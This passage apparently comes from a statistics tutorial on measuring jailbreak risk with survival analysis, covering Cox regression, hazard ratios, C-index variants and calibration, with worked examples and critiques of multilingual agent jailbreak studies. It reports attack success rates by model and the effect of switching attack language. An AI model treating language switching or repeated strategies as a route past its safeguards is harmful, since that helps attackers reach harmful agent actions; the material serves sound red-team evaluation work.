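Adaptation raises the pooled hazard as attackers learn, while selection lowers it as easy requests are broken and leave the pool, so the curve may look flat even when both are happening. Learning can also carry over between requests, since a universal jailbreak found on one may break hundreds of others that had survived every previous attempt.

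Testers who want a bound for adaptive attackers can count whole attack runs instead of attempts. If 300 independent attackers adapt as they like, use their full budgets and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is again about 1%, but per run. This bound applies to attackers with similar skill, information and budgets. The 300 serious runs would cost far more than 300 repeated prompts.

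## Cox regression and hazard ratios for jailbreaks

Red teams usually want to measure how large a difference is, which the log-rank test does not do, and to study several features at once. Cox regression, which the statistician David Cox proposed in 1972, does both.

### The model and the partial likelihood

For a run with one feature x, the hazard at attempt t is

h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(βx).

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard of a run with x = 0 and may have any shape. Raising x by one multiplies the hazard at every attempt by exp(β), the hazard ratio. With several features, βx becomes a sum with one coefficient per feature.

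Suppose that runs 1, 2, 4 and 7 of the eight invented runs used a language other than English (x = 1) and the rest used English (x = 0). Run 4 failed at attempt 5, when runs 4 to 8 were at risk, meaning that they were still going. Given that one of these five runs failed, the probability that it was run 4 is its share of their combined hazard:

h₀(5)e^β / (h₀(5)e^β + h₀(5) + h₀(5) + h₀(5)e^β + h₀(5)) = e^β / (2e^β + 3).

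The baseline hazard cancels because it multiplies every term. An analyst can therefore estimate β without knowing whether the hazard rises or falls with successive attempts.

The other three failures give similar fractions. Writing θ for e^β, their product is

L(θ) = θ/(4θ + 4) × θ/(3θ + 4) × θ/(2θ + 3) × 1/(θ + 2).

The estimate of θ is the value that maximizes this partial likelihood, about 4.3. The 95% confidence interval is 0.44 to 42, so eight runs are too few to show which language is more dangerous. Censored runs still affect the estimate, because they count in the denominators until they are censored.

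As with the C-index, only the order of the failures enters the calculation, so stretching all the times equally would leave θ at 4.3.

### From a hazard ratio to a probability

To get a probability of failure, the analyst must also estimate the baseline hazard. At each attempt with a failure, Breslow's estimator divides the number of failures by the sum of exp(βx) over the runs at risk. At attempt 5 this gives 1/(2 × 4.3 + 3), or 0.086. These values add up to 0.35 over all four failures, so the estimated chance that an English run survives ten attempts is exp(−0.35), or 70%. For the other languages it is exp(−4.3 × 0.35), or 22%.

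In general, the hazard ratio acts as a power of the baseline survival function:

S(t | x) = S₀(t)^exp(βx).

The same hazard ratio can mean very different changes in risk. A ratio of 2 squares the baseline survival probability, so 99% survival falls to about 98%, while 40% falls to 16%.

| Baseline probability of failure | With a hazard ratio of 2 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 0.99 |
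| 10% | 19% | 9 |
| 60% | 84% | 24 |
| 95% | 99.75% | 4.75 |

A developer who learns only that a new attack doubles the hazard cannot tell whether it adds one jailbreak per hundred runs or 24.

When time is counted in whole attempts, applying the formula for h(t | x) directly to the chance of failure can give probabilities above 100%. For example, doubling a 60% chance of failure at a single attempt would give 120%. The usual solution is to treat each attempt as an interval in which the hazard acts continuously. Doubling the hazard then gives a chance of failure of 1 − (1 − 0.60)², or 84%, which agrees with the table.

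### Many failures at the same attempt

The partial likelihood assumes that failures happen one at a time, but attempt counts contain many ties. In Topol's experiment, 26 prompts jailbroke Phi-3 within the first five attempts, so some must have succeeded on the same attempt number.

Suppose 30 of 100 English runs and 51 of 100 runs in another language fail on the first attempt. The hazard ratio is exactly 2, because the share of runs that survive is 0.70 in English and 0.70² = 0.49 in the other language. Breslow's approximation for ties keeps all 200 runs in the denominator for each of the 81 failures and gives an estimate of 1.70. Efron's approximation gradually removes the tied failures from the denominator and gives 1.97. When ties are common, a paper should state which approximation it used.

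An alternative is to model each attempt as a separate yes-or-no outcome. For the steps at which agents ended their episodes, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses the logistic regression

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = α_t + βx,

with a separate α_t for every step. Ties cause no difficulty here, and the α_t supply the baseline, so the fitted model gives probabilities directly. But exp(β) is now an odds ratio. In the example it is (51/49)/(30/70), or 2.43, and a reader who took it for a hazard ratio would overstate the effect. If the two failure rates were 1% and 1.99%, all three methods would give almost exactly 2.

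### Easy and hard requests

A pooled hazard ratio can mislead when prompts differ in difficulty. In the earlier collection, 10% of prompts are weak (p = 0.5) and 90% are strong (p = 0.001). Suppose a new attack has a hazard ratio of 2 for every prompt, which raises these probabilities to 0.75 and about 0.002. On the first attempt, the pooled hazard is 1.5 times as high under the new attack as under the old one. On the third, it is only half as high, because the new attack has already broken 94% of the weak prompts. An analyst who looked only at that attempt would conclude that the new attack was worse. By the eleventh attempt, hardly any weak prompts are left under either attack, and the pooled hazard is 1.9 times as high under the new one.

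Stratification avoids this by giving each request k its own baseline hazard:

h_k(t | x) = h₀ₖ(t) exp(βx).

Each failure is then compared only with other runs of the same request, but β is the same for all requests. If each request has two runs, one per condition, and ties are left out, the estimated hazard ratio is G/H, where G and H are the two counts from the stratified log-rank test. Phi-3 failed before Llama on at least 25 of Topol's prompts and after it on at most six, so its estimated hazard is at least four times Llama's.

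However, stratification makes forecasting harder. Each request's baseline has to be estimated from the few runs of that request, and a new request has no baseline.

### When the ratio changes over time

The Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every attempt. Models A and B from the log-rank example violate this assumption, because A's hazard is about 7.5 times B's at the first attempt and zero afterward. A Cox model fitted to ten attempts would give a single hazard ratio of roughly 1.2 to 1.4, depending on how ties are handled, which is wrong for both the first attempt and the later ones. A longer test would lower the ratio, because all the additional failures would be B's.

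Analysts usually check the proportional hazards assumption with Schoenfeld residuals. For each failure, the residual is the failed run's value of x minus the weighted average of x among the runs at risk, with weights exp(βx). In the eight-run example, the residuals are 0.19, 0.24, 0.26 and −0.68. They always sum to zero, apart from rounding, so analysts look for a trend over time. The negative value at the end would fit an effect of language that fades, but four failures are far too few to tell. With tens of thousands of observations, a test for a trend will flag departures too small to matter, so a plot of the residuals is more useful than the p-value.

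Some features change during a run, such as the length of the latest prompt or the number of refusals so far. A Cox model can include them by using each run's current value, x(t), whenever a run fails. This describes past runs well enough, but a forecast made at the start of a run would need future values of x.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* fitted a Cox model to 36,951 conversation turns from nine language models. The event was the first wrong answer after a correct one, within eight rounds of pressure from the user. The standard errors accounted for correlation between turns in the same conversation. Schoenfeld tests showed clear departures from proportional hazards for the change in meaning between consecutive prompts, but not for prompt length or most indicators of subject and difficulty.

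### Features that accumulate

The researchers measured drift, the change in meaning between the two prompts, as one minus the cosine similarity of their numerical representations. A large jump raised the hazard, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Cumulative drift, the running total of these jumps, had hazard ratios below 1. They concluded that gradual drift is "genuinely protective" because models adapt to a changing conversation.

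To rule out a statistical artefact, they fitted an accelerated failure time model, in which features stretch or shrink the time to failure. Cumulative drift appeared to lengthen that time by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. But this model used summaries of drift for each conversation, and a running total grows as a conversation continues. Suppose every prompt differs from the previous one by 0.3 and drift has no effect on when a conversation fails. A conversation that fails at round 2 ends with a total of 0.3, and one that reaches round 8 ends with 2.1. A regression of survival time on total drift would still find a strong protective effect, because longer conversations accumulate more drift.

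The Cox model avoids this error because it compares conversations at the same round. In the example above, all conversations would have the same total at any given round, so the data would show no effect. Selection can still make past drift look protective.

Suppose there are 200 conversations, 100 with a large jump in the first round and 100 without. In each group, 50 questions are fragile and 50 never fail. A round with a jump breaks 80% of fragile questions, and an ordinary round breaks 20%. No jumps occur after the first round.

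| First round | Failures in round 1 | Left: fragile | Left: sturdy | Failures in round 2 | Hazard in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large jump | 40 | 10 | 50 | 2 | 3.3% |
| No jump | 10 | 40 | 50 | 8 | 8.9% |

In round 2, conversations with more accumulated drift have less than half the hazard of the others because the jumps had already caused most of the fragile conversations to fail in round 1. Over both rounds, 42 conversations with a jump failed, compared with 18 without, so the jumps were not protective. Randomly assigning the jumps would not remove the bias from the round 2 comparison, but counting failures from the moment of assignment would.

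Another result in the same paper makes it harder to accept that cumulative drift is protective. The paper defines high-risk conversations as the quarter with the most cumulative drift, and this group broke down soonest. Both findings could hold, because conversations with more cumulative drift tend to have larger jumps, and the hazard ratio for cumulative drift applies only when the current jump is held fixed. But a developer who took "protective" literally and encouraged more drift could make failures more common. Anyone who uses the number of earlier refusals, tokens or tool calls to explain why some attack runs last longer could make the same mistake.

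### Attack language in tests of agents

The most detailed use of Cox regression on jailbreaks so far is a study by Talokar and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested whether the language of an attack changes the risk for agents that can use tools. The requests covered 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, a public benchmark. Each behaviour had four versions, which differed in how detailed they were and whether they named the relevant tools, for a total of 176 prompts.

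An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each prompt, with at most ten turns per strategy, and stopped at the first success. An attempt succeeded only if the agent completed every step of the plan. Time was the number of strategies tried, so jailbreaks on the second and tenth turns of strategy 3 had the same failure time. Every language used the same plans, written in English, which makes the comparison between languages fairer.

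In English, the attack success rate was about 85% for Qwen3-Next, 68% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Talokar and colleagues summarised each model's Kaplan–Meier discovery curve, which here is the same as a running count, by its Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery:

RMJD(S_max) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S_max),

where Dis(s) is the estimated probability of a jailbreak within s strategies and S_max is the budget, here ten.

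The measure averages a score over runs, which is 11 − k for a run that breaks on strategy k and 0 for an unbroken run. It ranges from 0 to 10, is higher for models that break sooner or more often, and is closely related to the restricted mean. Qwen3-Next had the highest value, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same order as for the success rates. The success rates limit the possible values to between 0.85 and 8.5 for Qwen3-Next and between 0.29 and 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

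RMJD is a single number, so it can be the same for models whose curves differ greatly. For example, a model that breaks on the first strategy for 10% of prompts and never for the rest scores 1.0, as does a model that breaks on the tenth strategy for every prompt.

To compare languages, Talokar and colleagues fitted a Cox model stratified by harmful intent, with English as the reference. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the hazard ratios.

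| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Earlier studies of chatbots found that languages with little training data were easier to attack. Urdu and Telugu, the two such languages in this study, show no common pattern. Urdu raised the hazard for Gemini 3 Flash, Telugu lowered it for Qwen3-Next, and every hazard ratio interval for GPT-5.1 includes 1.

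The Telugu interval is centred on a hazard ratio of about 0.57, but the success rate fell only from 85% in English to 80% in Telugu. Applying 0.57 to the overall English rate would predict about 66%. The actual drop was smaller because the ratio applies within each request, and many requests break so easily that a lower hazard only delays the jailbreak. Telugu therefore mostly made the attacker try more strategies. A request that breaks 99.9% of the time in English, for example, would still break about 98% of the time at that ratio.

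The lower hazard may not reflect stronger safeguards either. Talokar and colleagues read the conversations and found that Qwen3-Next often used its tools imperfectly in Hindi and Telugu, so the output did not achieve the attacker's goal. Its average score on AgentHarm's own checks, which give credit for partial completion, was slightly higher in Telugu than in English. But its scores on harmless tasks were similar in all seven languages, so a general lack of skill cannot be the whole explanation.

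Judge errors are less likely to explain the result. The judge that decided whether a step was complete had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.97 on 56 hand-checked samples in Urdu and Telugu. But the check did not cover English, and a hazard ratio can be biased if the judge is more accurate in one language than in the other.

Talokar and colleagues also counted a prompt as broken if the attack succeeded in any of the seven languages. For GPT-5.1, this raised the success rate from 44% in English to 77%. They interpret the increase as the added risk from language switching, but the combined attack also had seven times as many attempts, so the right comparison would be seventy strategies in English.

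### Eighteen comparisons on 44 behaviours

If language had no effect on any model, about one of the 18 intervals would exclude 1 by chance. Five do, which suggests that some of the differences are real. But the six comparisons for each model share the same English runs. If Gemini 3 Flash happened to do unusually well in English, all six of its ratios would be too high.

A Bonferroni correction for 18 comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.0028. P-values calculated from the intervals are roughly 0.00002 for Telugu on Qwen3-Next and 0.002 for Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash, both below the threshold. Ukrainian on Gemini 3 Flash, at about 0.005, and the other two are above it.

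A more serious problem is that a language may affect all four versions of a behaviour in the same way. Stratification removes the difficulty the versions share, but not this shared effect. If a behaviour depends on a term that translates badly into Telugu, the attack may fail on all four versions for that one reason, and the analysis will count it as four pieces of evidence. Talokar and colleagues report no adjustment for this.

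The effect on the intervals depends on ρ, the correlation between versions of a behaviour in how they respond to a language. With groups of four, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + 3ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Telugu, Qwen3-Next | Urdu, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 0.44–0.74 | 1.18–2.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.38–0.86 | 1.00–2.45 |
| 1 | 0.34–0.96 | 0.89–2.76 |

Before the Bonferroni correction, the Telugu result remains significant even if the four versions of each behaviour are complete duplicates, but after the correction it remains significant only if ρ is below about a third. The Urdu result is much less secure. With the original data, Talokar and colleagues could settle this by computing standard errors clustered by behaviour, or by resampling the 44 behaviours instead of the 176 prompts. They could also report how they handled ties, since many prompts probably succeeded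 with the same early strategies, and a test of proportional hazards, since an effect of language might disappear after the first few strategies.

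## What Harrell's C-index measures

Harrell's C-index measures how well risk scores match the order in which runs failed. The score can be the relative hazard, exp(βx), that a fitted Cox model gives each new run, or the probability of failure that another predictor gives it. Harrell, Califf and colleagues introduced the index in *Evaluating the yield of medical tests* (1982), which studied how much a medical test adds to what a doctor already knows about a patient's prospects. Their example was the treadmill test for suspected heart disease, which added surprisingly little to basic clinical measurements.

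### Counting pairs

The index looks at runs two at a time. A pair is comparable if one run failed while the other was still going, so that the records show which failed first. It is concordant if the run that failed first had the higher risk score. In the notation of Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *The C-index Multiverse*, Harrell's estimator is essentially

C-index = Σ δᵢ I(tᵢ < tⱼ) I(rᵢ > rⱼ) / Σ δᵢ I(tᵢ < tⱼ).

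Here rᵢ is the risk score of run i, I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sums cover every ordered pair of runs. The numerator counts concordant pairs and the denominator counts comparable ones. A value of 1 means every comparable pair is in the right order. Random scores get 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the predictor tends to rank runs backwards.

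Suppose a predictor had given the eight invented runs the following probabilities of failing by attempt 8.

| Run | Outcome | Risk score | Pairs in which it failed first | Concordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed at attempt 2 | 0.90 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Failed at attempt 3 | 0.80 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | Stopped after attempt 4 | 0.70 | – | – |
| 4 | Failed at attempt 5 | 0.50 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | Stopped after attempt 6 | 0.55 | – | – |
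| 6 | Failed at attempt 8 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | Unbroken after attempt 10 | 0.35 | – | – |
| 8 | Unbroken after attempt 10 | 0.20 | – | – |

Of the 28 possible pairs, 19 are comparable and 17 of those are concordant, so the C-index is 17/19, or 0.895. The predictor misranked two pairs. Run 5 outlasted run 4 and run 7 outlasted run 6, both despite higher scores. Random scores would rank at least 17 of the 19 pairs correctly only about 1.8% of the time, so even eight runs are some evidence that this predictor ranks better than chance.

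The C-index excludes the other nine pairs because nobody knows which run would have lasted longer. Run 3 stopped after attempt 4, so we can't compare it with runs 4 to 8. Nor can we compare run 5 with runs 6 to 8, or run 7 with run 8, since both of those used up the budget without failing. If testers had continued every run until it failed, the C-index could have been anywhere from 0.61 to 0.93.

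The C-index is a fair test of a predictor only if the analyst calculates it on runs that were not used to build that predictor. Harrell, Lee and Mark warn in *Multivariable prognostic models* (1996) that careless modelling can produce inaccurate predictions for new patients.

### A score for the predictor

Calculating a C-index requires risk scores as well as failure times. Topol's experiment produced survival curves for three language models but no risk scores for the prompts, so it has no C-index. Someone could use those data to build a predictor and calculate its C-index, but the result would not show which of the three models is hardest to jailbreak.

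Two models of very different strength can have the same C-index. Suppose testers send 100 requests to each of two models, and all the failures happen on the first attempt. The weak model fails on 90 requests and the strong one on 10, so each has 90 × 10 = 900 comparable pairs. If a predictor ranks 720 of those pairs correctly for each model, the C-index is 0.80 for both, although one model fails nine times as often as the other.

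The C-index also depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. If every request has the same hazard, there is nothing to rank, and any predictor will score about 0.5. This is true whether the hazard is 50% per attempt or one in a million, even if the predictor gets every probability right.

The Cox model shows how large the differences have to be. If one run's hazard is θ times another's, and one of them fails while the other is still going, the probability that the riskier run failed first is

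θ / (1 + θ),

apart from small corrections for counting time in whole attempts. A hazard ratio of 1.1 gives 52%, a ratio of 2 gives 67%, and it takes a ratio of 9 to reach 90%. The largest language effect that Talokar and colleagues found was a hazard ratio of about 0.57 for Telugu on Qwen3-Next. With the same request in both languages, the English run would fail first only about 64% of the time. A feature can therefore have a clear effect on risk and still contribute little to the C-index.

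Hartman and colleagues made a similar objection in a 2023 paper on medical predictors, which Statistics Views' *Lay abstract for Statistics in Medicine article* summarises. Many pairs of patients differ so little in risk that their order has no clinical importance, but the index gives these pairs the same weight as any others. A very useful predictor may therefore not score highly. Influential guidelines suggest that a predictor needs a C-index above 0.7 for clinical use, but Hartman and colleagues consider this threshold arbitrary. For a single pair of runs, 0.7 corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 2.3.

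*A cautionary note on two measures of explained variation in survival analysis* shows that the C-index can fall when an analyst adds a significant feature to a correctly specified model, even without censoring or ties. The C-index is therefore a poor guide for choosing which features of an attack to include in a predictor.

### Tied scores and tied attempts

Predictors of jailbreaks often rely on features with few possible values, such as the language or topic of a request, so many runs get the same risk score. The usual rule gives half credit for a comparable pair with tied scores. The formula, which also appears in *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance*, is then

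C-index = (c + e/2) / (c + d + e),

where c is the number of concordant pairs, d the number in the wrong order and e the number with tied scores.

In the Cox example, runs 1, 2, 4 and 7 used a language other than English. A predictor based only on language would give those four runs the same score and all the others a single lower score. Of the 19 comparable pairs, 11 would be concordant, one would be in the wrong order and seven would have tied scores. Giving each tied pair half credit produces a C-index of 14.5/19, or 0.76. Giving ties no credit lowers it to 0.58, and dropping the tied pairs raises it to 0.92. Sierra and colleagues found that R and Python packages differ in how they treat tied scores, often without documenting this clearly.

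Tied times are just as common, because a limit of ten attempts allows only ten different failure times. If two runs failed on the same attempt, most packages leave the pair out. A run that failed on the last attempt and one that survived it also have equal recorded times, so a strict reading of tᵢ < tⱼ excludes that pair too. But the testers saw both responses and know which run lasted longer, so for attack attempts the pair should count.

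Suppose testers start 100 runs with a budget of three attempts, ten runs fail on each attempt, and 70 remain unbroken. The strict rule gives 1,700 comparable pairs. Pairing the failures on attempt 3 with the unbroken runs adds another 700, which is 29% of the new total. According to Sierra and colleagues, most packages include these pairs, but the R package survC1 does not.

With a budget of one attempt, every recorded time is 1, so the strict rule excludes every pair. If the analyst includes tied times, the C-index becomes the share of pairs, each with one jailbroken run and one unbroken run, in which the jailbroken run had the higher score. This is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure for predictors of yes-or-no outcomes.

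### Budgets, early stops and resistant models

The budget can change the C-index even if the predictor and the attacked model stay the same. With a limit of four attempts, the eight-run example would have 13 comparable pairs, all concordant, for a perfect score of 1. With five attempts the score would be 16/17, or 0.94, and with ten it is 0.895. Both of the predictor's mistakes involve runs that failed relatively late, so they don't show up in a short test.

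Early failures also have more influence because more runs are still going when they happen. Runs 1 and 2 supply 13 of the 19 pairs. Therneau and Watson (2017) found that the index is mathematically equivalent to a test statistic from a Cox model in which the effect of a feature varies over time. This means that the pair count compares each failure with all the runs then at risk and weights it by the number of those runs.

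This matters if a predictor becomes less accurate as a run goes on. *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data* (Brentnall and Cuzick, 2016) reports that medical predictors often lose strength with time, and that the usual estimates then depend on the length of follow-up. The same could easily happen with jailbreaks. The wording of the first prompt may predict an early failure quite well but be of little use for predicting failure at attempt 50, by which time the attacker has rewritten the prompt many times. Heavy censoring removes many of these later comparisons. According to the documentation of the Python package scikit-survival, Harrell's index is biased upwards when much of the test data is censored.

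Resistant models cause a different problem, since every comparable pair must include at least one successful prompt. Only four of Topol's 60 prompts broke Qwen 3, so at most 230 of the 1,770 possible pairs are comparable. In 224 of them, a successful prompt is paired with one of the 56 unsuccessful ones. These pairs are far from independent, because each successful prompt appears in 56 of them. If a predictor moved one of the four successful prompts from the top of the ranking to the bottom, its C-index could fall by about 0.25.

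If the model never fails, there are no comparable pairs and the C-index is undefined. Adding more requests doesn't change this unless the model fails on some of them.

### Pooling weak and strong models

An analyst with too few failures may combine runs from several models. This can raise the C-index even if the predictor cannot rank requests within any single model.

Suppose a weak model fails on 80 of 100 requests and a strong one on 10 of 100, with all failures on the first attempt. A predictor gives every run on the weak model a higher score than any run on the strong one, but its ranking within each model is no better than chance.

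| Pair | Comparable pairs | Concordant |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs on the weak model | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 800 |
| Both runs on the strong model | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| Weak model failed, strong model unbroken | 80 × 90 = 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Strong model failed, weak model unbroken | 10 × 20 = 200 | 0 |
| All runs | 9,900 | 8,450 |

The C-index is 0.50 for each model separately and 0.85 for the pooled runs. Almost three quarters of the comparable pairs contain a failure on the weak model and an unbroken run on the strong one, and knowing the two models' success rates is enough to order those pairs. The pooled figure is correct for ranking all 200 runs, but it would badly mislead a red team choosing which requests to try against the strong model.

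Pooling can also make a good predictor look poor. If the scores ranked requests perfectly within each model but were always higher for the strong model, the separate C-indices would be 1.00 and the pooled one 0.27. Sierra and colleagues saw a milder form of this with DeepHit, a neural network for survival prediction. They trained it five times on different parts of a breast cancer dataset, and the predicted survival curves differed between the five versions. DeepHit's C-index was particularly low when they combined all the patients into one ranking.

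The simplest remedy is to count only pairs of runs on the same model. In the pooling example, this gives 1,250/2,500, or 0.50. The same precaution applies to attack methods, safeguard versions and any other groups with very different failure rates.

### Uno's weights for early stops

Two variants of the index are in wide use. The version Uno and colleagues proposed in 2011 corrects for runs that stop early by giving more weight to later failures, which makes up for the pairs that early stops remove.

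Let Q(t) be the probability that testers have not stopped a run before attempt t, given that it has not failed. If stopping is independent of failure, both runs in a pair are still under observation at attempt t with probability Q(t)². Uno's version therefore weights each comparable pair by 1/Q(t)², where t is the attempt at which the earlier failure happened. Analysts estimate Q with a Kaplan–Meier curve in which stopping is the event and failure is censoring.

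In the eight-run example, one of the six runs still going stopped after attempt 4, so Q falls to 5/6. One of the remaining four stopped after attempt 6, which lowers Q to 5/6 × 3/4, or 0.625. Pairs in which run 1 or run 2 failed first keep a weight of 1. Those in which run 4 failed first now count 1.44 times, and those in which run 6 failed first count 2.56 times:

(7 + 6 + 3 × 1.44 + 1 × 2.56) / (7 + 6 + 4 × 1.44 + 2 × 2.56) = 0.83.

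The result is lower than Harrell's 0.895 because both of the predictor's mistakes are in the pairs that gained weight.

The weights do not restore the nine missing pairs. *Accounting for Heavy Censoring in Evaluating the Risk Stratification Abilities* (2025), a study of predictors for Huntington's disease, points out that the discarded pairs contribute only indirectly, through the estimate of Q. If every run has the same budget and none stops early, all the weights are 1 and Uno's version equals Harrell's. Uno's version would therefore give the same result as Harrell's in an experiment like Topol's, however many runs were censored at attempt 10.

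The weights can also become very large. If only 10% of unbroken runs are still under observation at attempt 50, each pair with a failure at that attempt gets a weight of 100, and one or two failures may determine the result. Uno and colleagues recommended ignoring failures after a chosen time for this reason, but Sierra and colleagues found that several packages set no limit by default. In their simulations, Uno's version was closer to the true value on average than Harrell's under heavy censoring, but it varied more between datasets.

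Uno's original weights are correct only if stopping is unrelated to both the failure time and the features of the run. If testers choose different limits for different types of request, the analyst can estimate Q separately for each type. If they abandon runs because the model looks strong, no common version of the C-index is reliable. Lillelund and colleagues tested this on simulated data with known true failure times and about 70% of cases censored. As the link between stopping and failure strengthened, a Cox model's true C-index fell from 0.634 to 0.609. The estimates also became less accurate, and could even make the model appear to improve. Da Silva and Alvares reran this experiment with the original code and matched the true C-indices to within 0.0004.

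### Antolini's version for crossing survival curves

Harrell's index requires one risk score per run. One score is enough in a Cox model with fixed features, because the run with the higher hazard has the lower predicted survival at every attempt. Other predictors can produce survival curves that cross, so one run is riskier at first and the other is riskier later. In 2005, Antolini and colleagues proposed a version that compares the two runs' predicted survival at the attempt when the first of them failed. The pair is concordant if the run that failed had the lower predicted survival.

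The curves for models A and B from the log-rank example cross because A can fail only on the first attempt, while B has a steady hazard. By attempt 3, the probability of failure is 50% for A and 19% for B. By attempt 20, it is still 50% for A but 75% for B. Suppose testers make 100 runs of up to 20 attempts on each model, and a predictor gives exactly these curves. The table covers only pairs with one run on A and one on B.

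| Basis for ranking the runs | C-index |
|---|---|
| Probability of failure by attempt 3 (Harrell) | 0.55 |
| Probability of failure by attempt 20 (Harrell) | 0.45 |
| Survival curves at the time of each failure (Antolini) | 0.71 |

All three figures come from the same correct predictions. Antolini's version does better because it can change the order of the two models when the curves cross at attempt 10. But it still ranks a pair wrongly when a run on B fails at, say, attempt 5 while a run on A is unbroken, because A has the higher accumulated probability of failure then, even though its remaining runs are no longer at risk. Ranking the runs by their current hazard would give 0.96. Sierra and colleagues describe a recent hazard-based version by Gandy and Matcham.

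Kejžar and Stare (2021), in *A note on generalisations of the concordance index for survival data*, add that Harrell's index is unsuitable for features that change during follow-up. The number of refusals in an attack run is one such feature.

Antolini's version of the C-index does not correct for censoring. Faruk, Palczewski and Aivaliotis (2025) show in *A new discrimination measure for assessing predictive performance of non-linear survival models* that this can bias the index, and they propose a time-dependent form of Uno's index that removes the bias.

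### When the versions disagree

*Beyond Cox Models* (Rossi, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) compares eight prediction methods on three synthetic and three medical datasets. One synthetic dataset has strongly non-proportional hazards. SurvTRACE, a neural network that allows crossing curves, had an Antolini index of 0.9 on that dataset, compared with almost 0.8 for a method that assumes proportional hazards. The two methods scored about the same on Harrell's index, averaged over three time points. The paper concludes that researchers have often underestimated flexible methods by using Harrell's index where it does not apply.

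Results on the breast cancer data that Sierra and colleagues used are a reason to be cautious about Antolini's index. DeepHit ranked first of five methods under that index, with 0.660 to the next method's 0.659. Under a version with Uno's weights and a ten-year limit, it came last with 0.591, while the other four scored between 0.635 and 0.641. Sierra and colleagues think DeepHit probably did better under Antolini's index because its training rewards the same kind of ordering that the index measures. If so, a high score may partly reflect the choice of training target.

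With several versions available, researchers can also pick whichever one favours their method. *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures* calls this "C-hacking" and also applies the term to the mistake of comparing values from different versions. In its example, one method appears to beat a Cox model because its score of 0.897 comes from a different index than the Cox model's 0.852. When both are evaluated with Antolini's index, the Cox model scores higher. The paper recommends choosing the measure before seeing any results.

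Some differences in reported C-indices come only from the software. Sierra and colleagues found that the Python package pysurvival reports either the C-index or one minus the C-index, whichever is larger. A predictor that put 80% of comparable pairs of attack runs in the wrong order would therefore appear to put 80% of them in the right order.

For attack runs, the right version depends on how the red team will use the predictor. If the team ranks its requests once, before testing begins, Harrell's or Uno's version directly evaluates the single score it uses for each request. If the team reorders the unbroken runs after every attempt, a time-dependent version matches its procedure more closely. All three versions are unsuitable for a team that needs the probability of a jailbreak, because none is a proper scoring rule and dividing every predicted probability by ten would leave them unchanged.

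## Calibration and scores for predicted failure probabilities

A red team that needs the probability of a jailbreak has to check that predicted probabilities match how often jailbreaks occur. If a predictor gives each of 100 runs a 30% chance of failing by attempt 8, about 30 of them should fail by then. Statisticians call this agreement calibration, and the C-index does not measure it.

### Why the C-index misses wrong probabilities

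Let g be any strictly increasing function, such as division by ten. The proof takes two lines:

1. For any two runs, g(rᵢ) > g(rⱼ) exactly when rᵢ > rⱼ, and g(rᵢ) = g(rⱼ) exactly when rᵢ = rⱼ.
2. The C-index uses the risk scores only in these comparisons, so replacing every r with g(r) leaves it unchanged.

The predictor gave the eight invented runs chances of failing by attempt 8 ranging from 20% to 90%, with a mean of 54%. Dividing them all by ten gives a range of 2% to 9% and a mean of 5%. The C-index is 0.895 in both cases. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the true probability of failing by attempt 8 is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 93%, so the records are consistent with the original mean but not with the reduced one.

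A predictor can also be well calibrated without ranking runs by risk. One that gives every run a 60% chance matches the Kaplan–Meier estimate exactly, but all its scores are tied, so its C-index is 0.5. It would help a provider estimate the total number of jailbreaks but would not help a red team choose which requests to try first.

### Calibration on average and by risk group

Comparing the mean prediction with the overall risk, as above, checks calibration on average. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* calls this by its common name, "calibration-in-the-large". *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes a version that covers all times by comparing the average predicted survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier curve.

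Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose testers make 300 runs, none of which stops early, and sort them into three groups of 100 by predicted risk.

| Risk group | Mean predicted probability | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20% |
| Middle | 30% | 35% |
| High | 70% | 55% |
| All runs | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated on average, but its predictions are too extreme. A developer who relied on them to find safe requests would see twice as many failures in the low-risk group as predicted.

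If some runs stop early, the analyst replaces the share that failed with a Kaplan–Meier estimate for each group. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, describe a test of whether the gaps are larger than chance would explain. For a group of n runs with mean prediction p and observed risk q, the contribution to the test statistic is

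n(q − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

The three groups contribute 11.1, 1.2 and 10.7, for a total of 23.0. The 5% threshold for three groups is about 6.0, so a total this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

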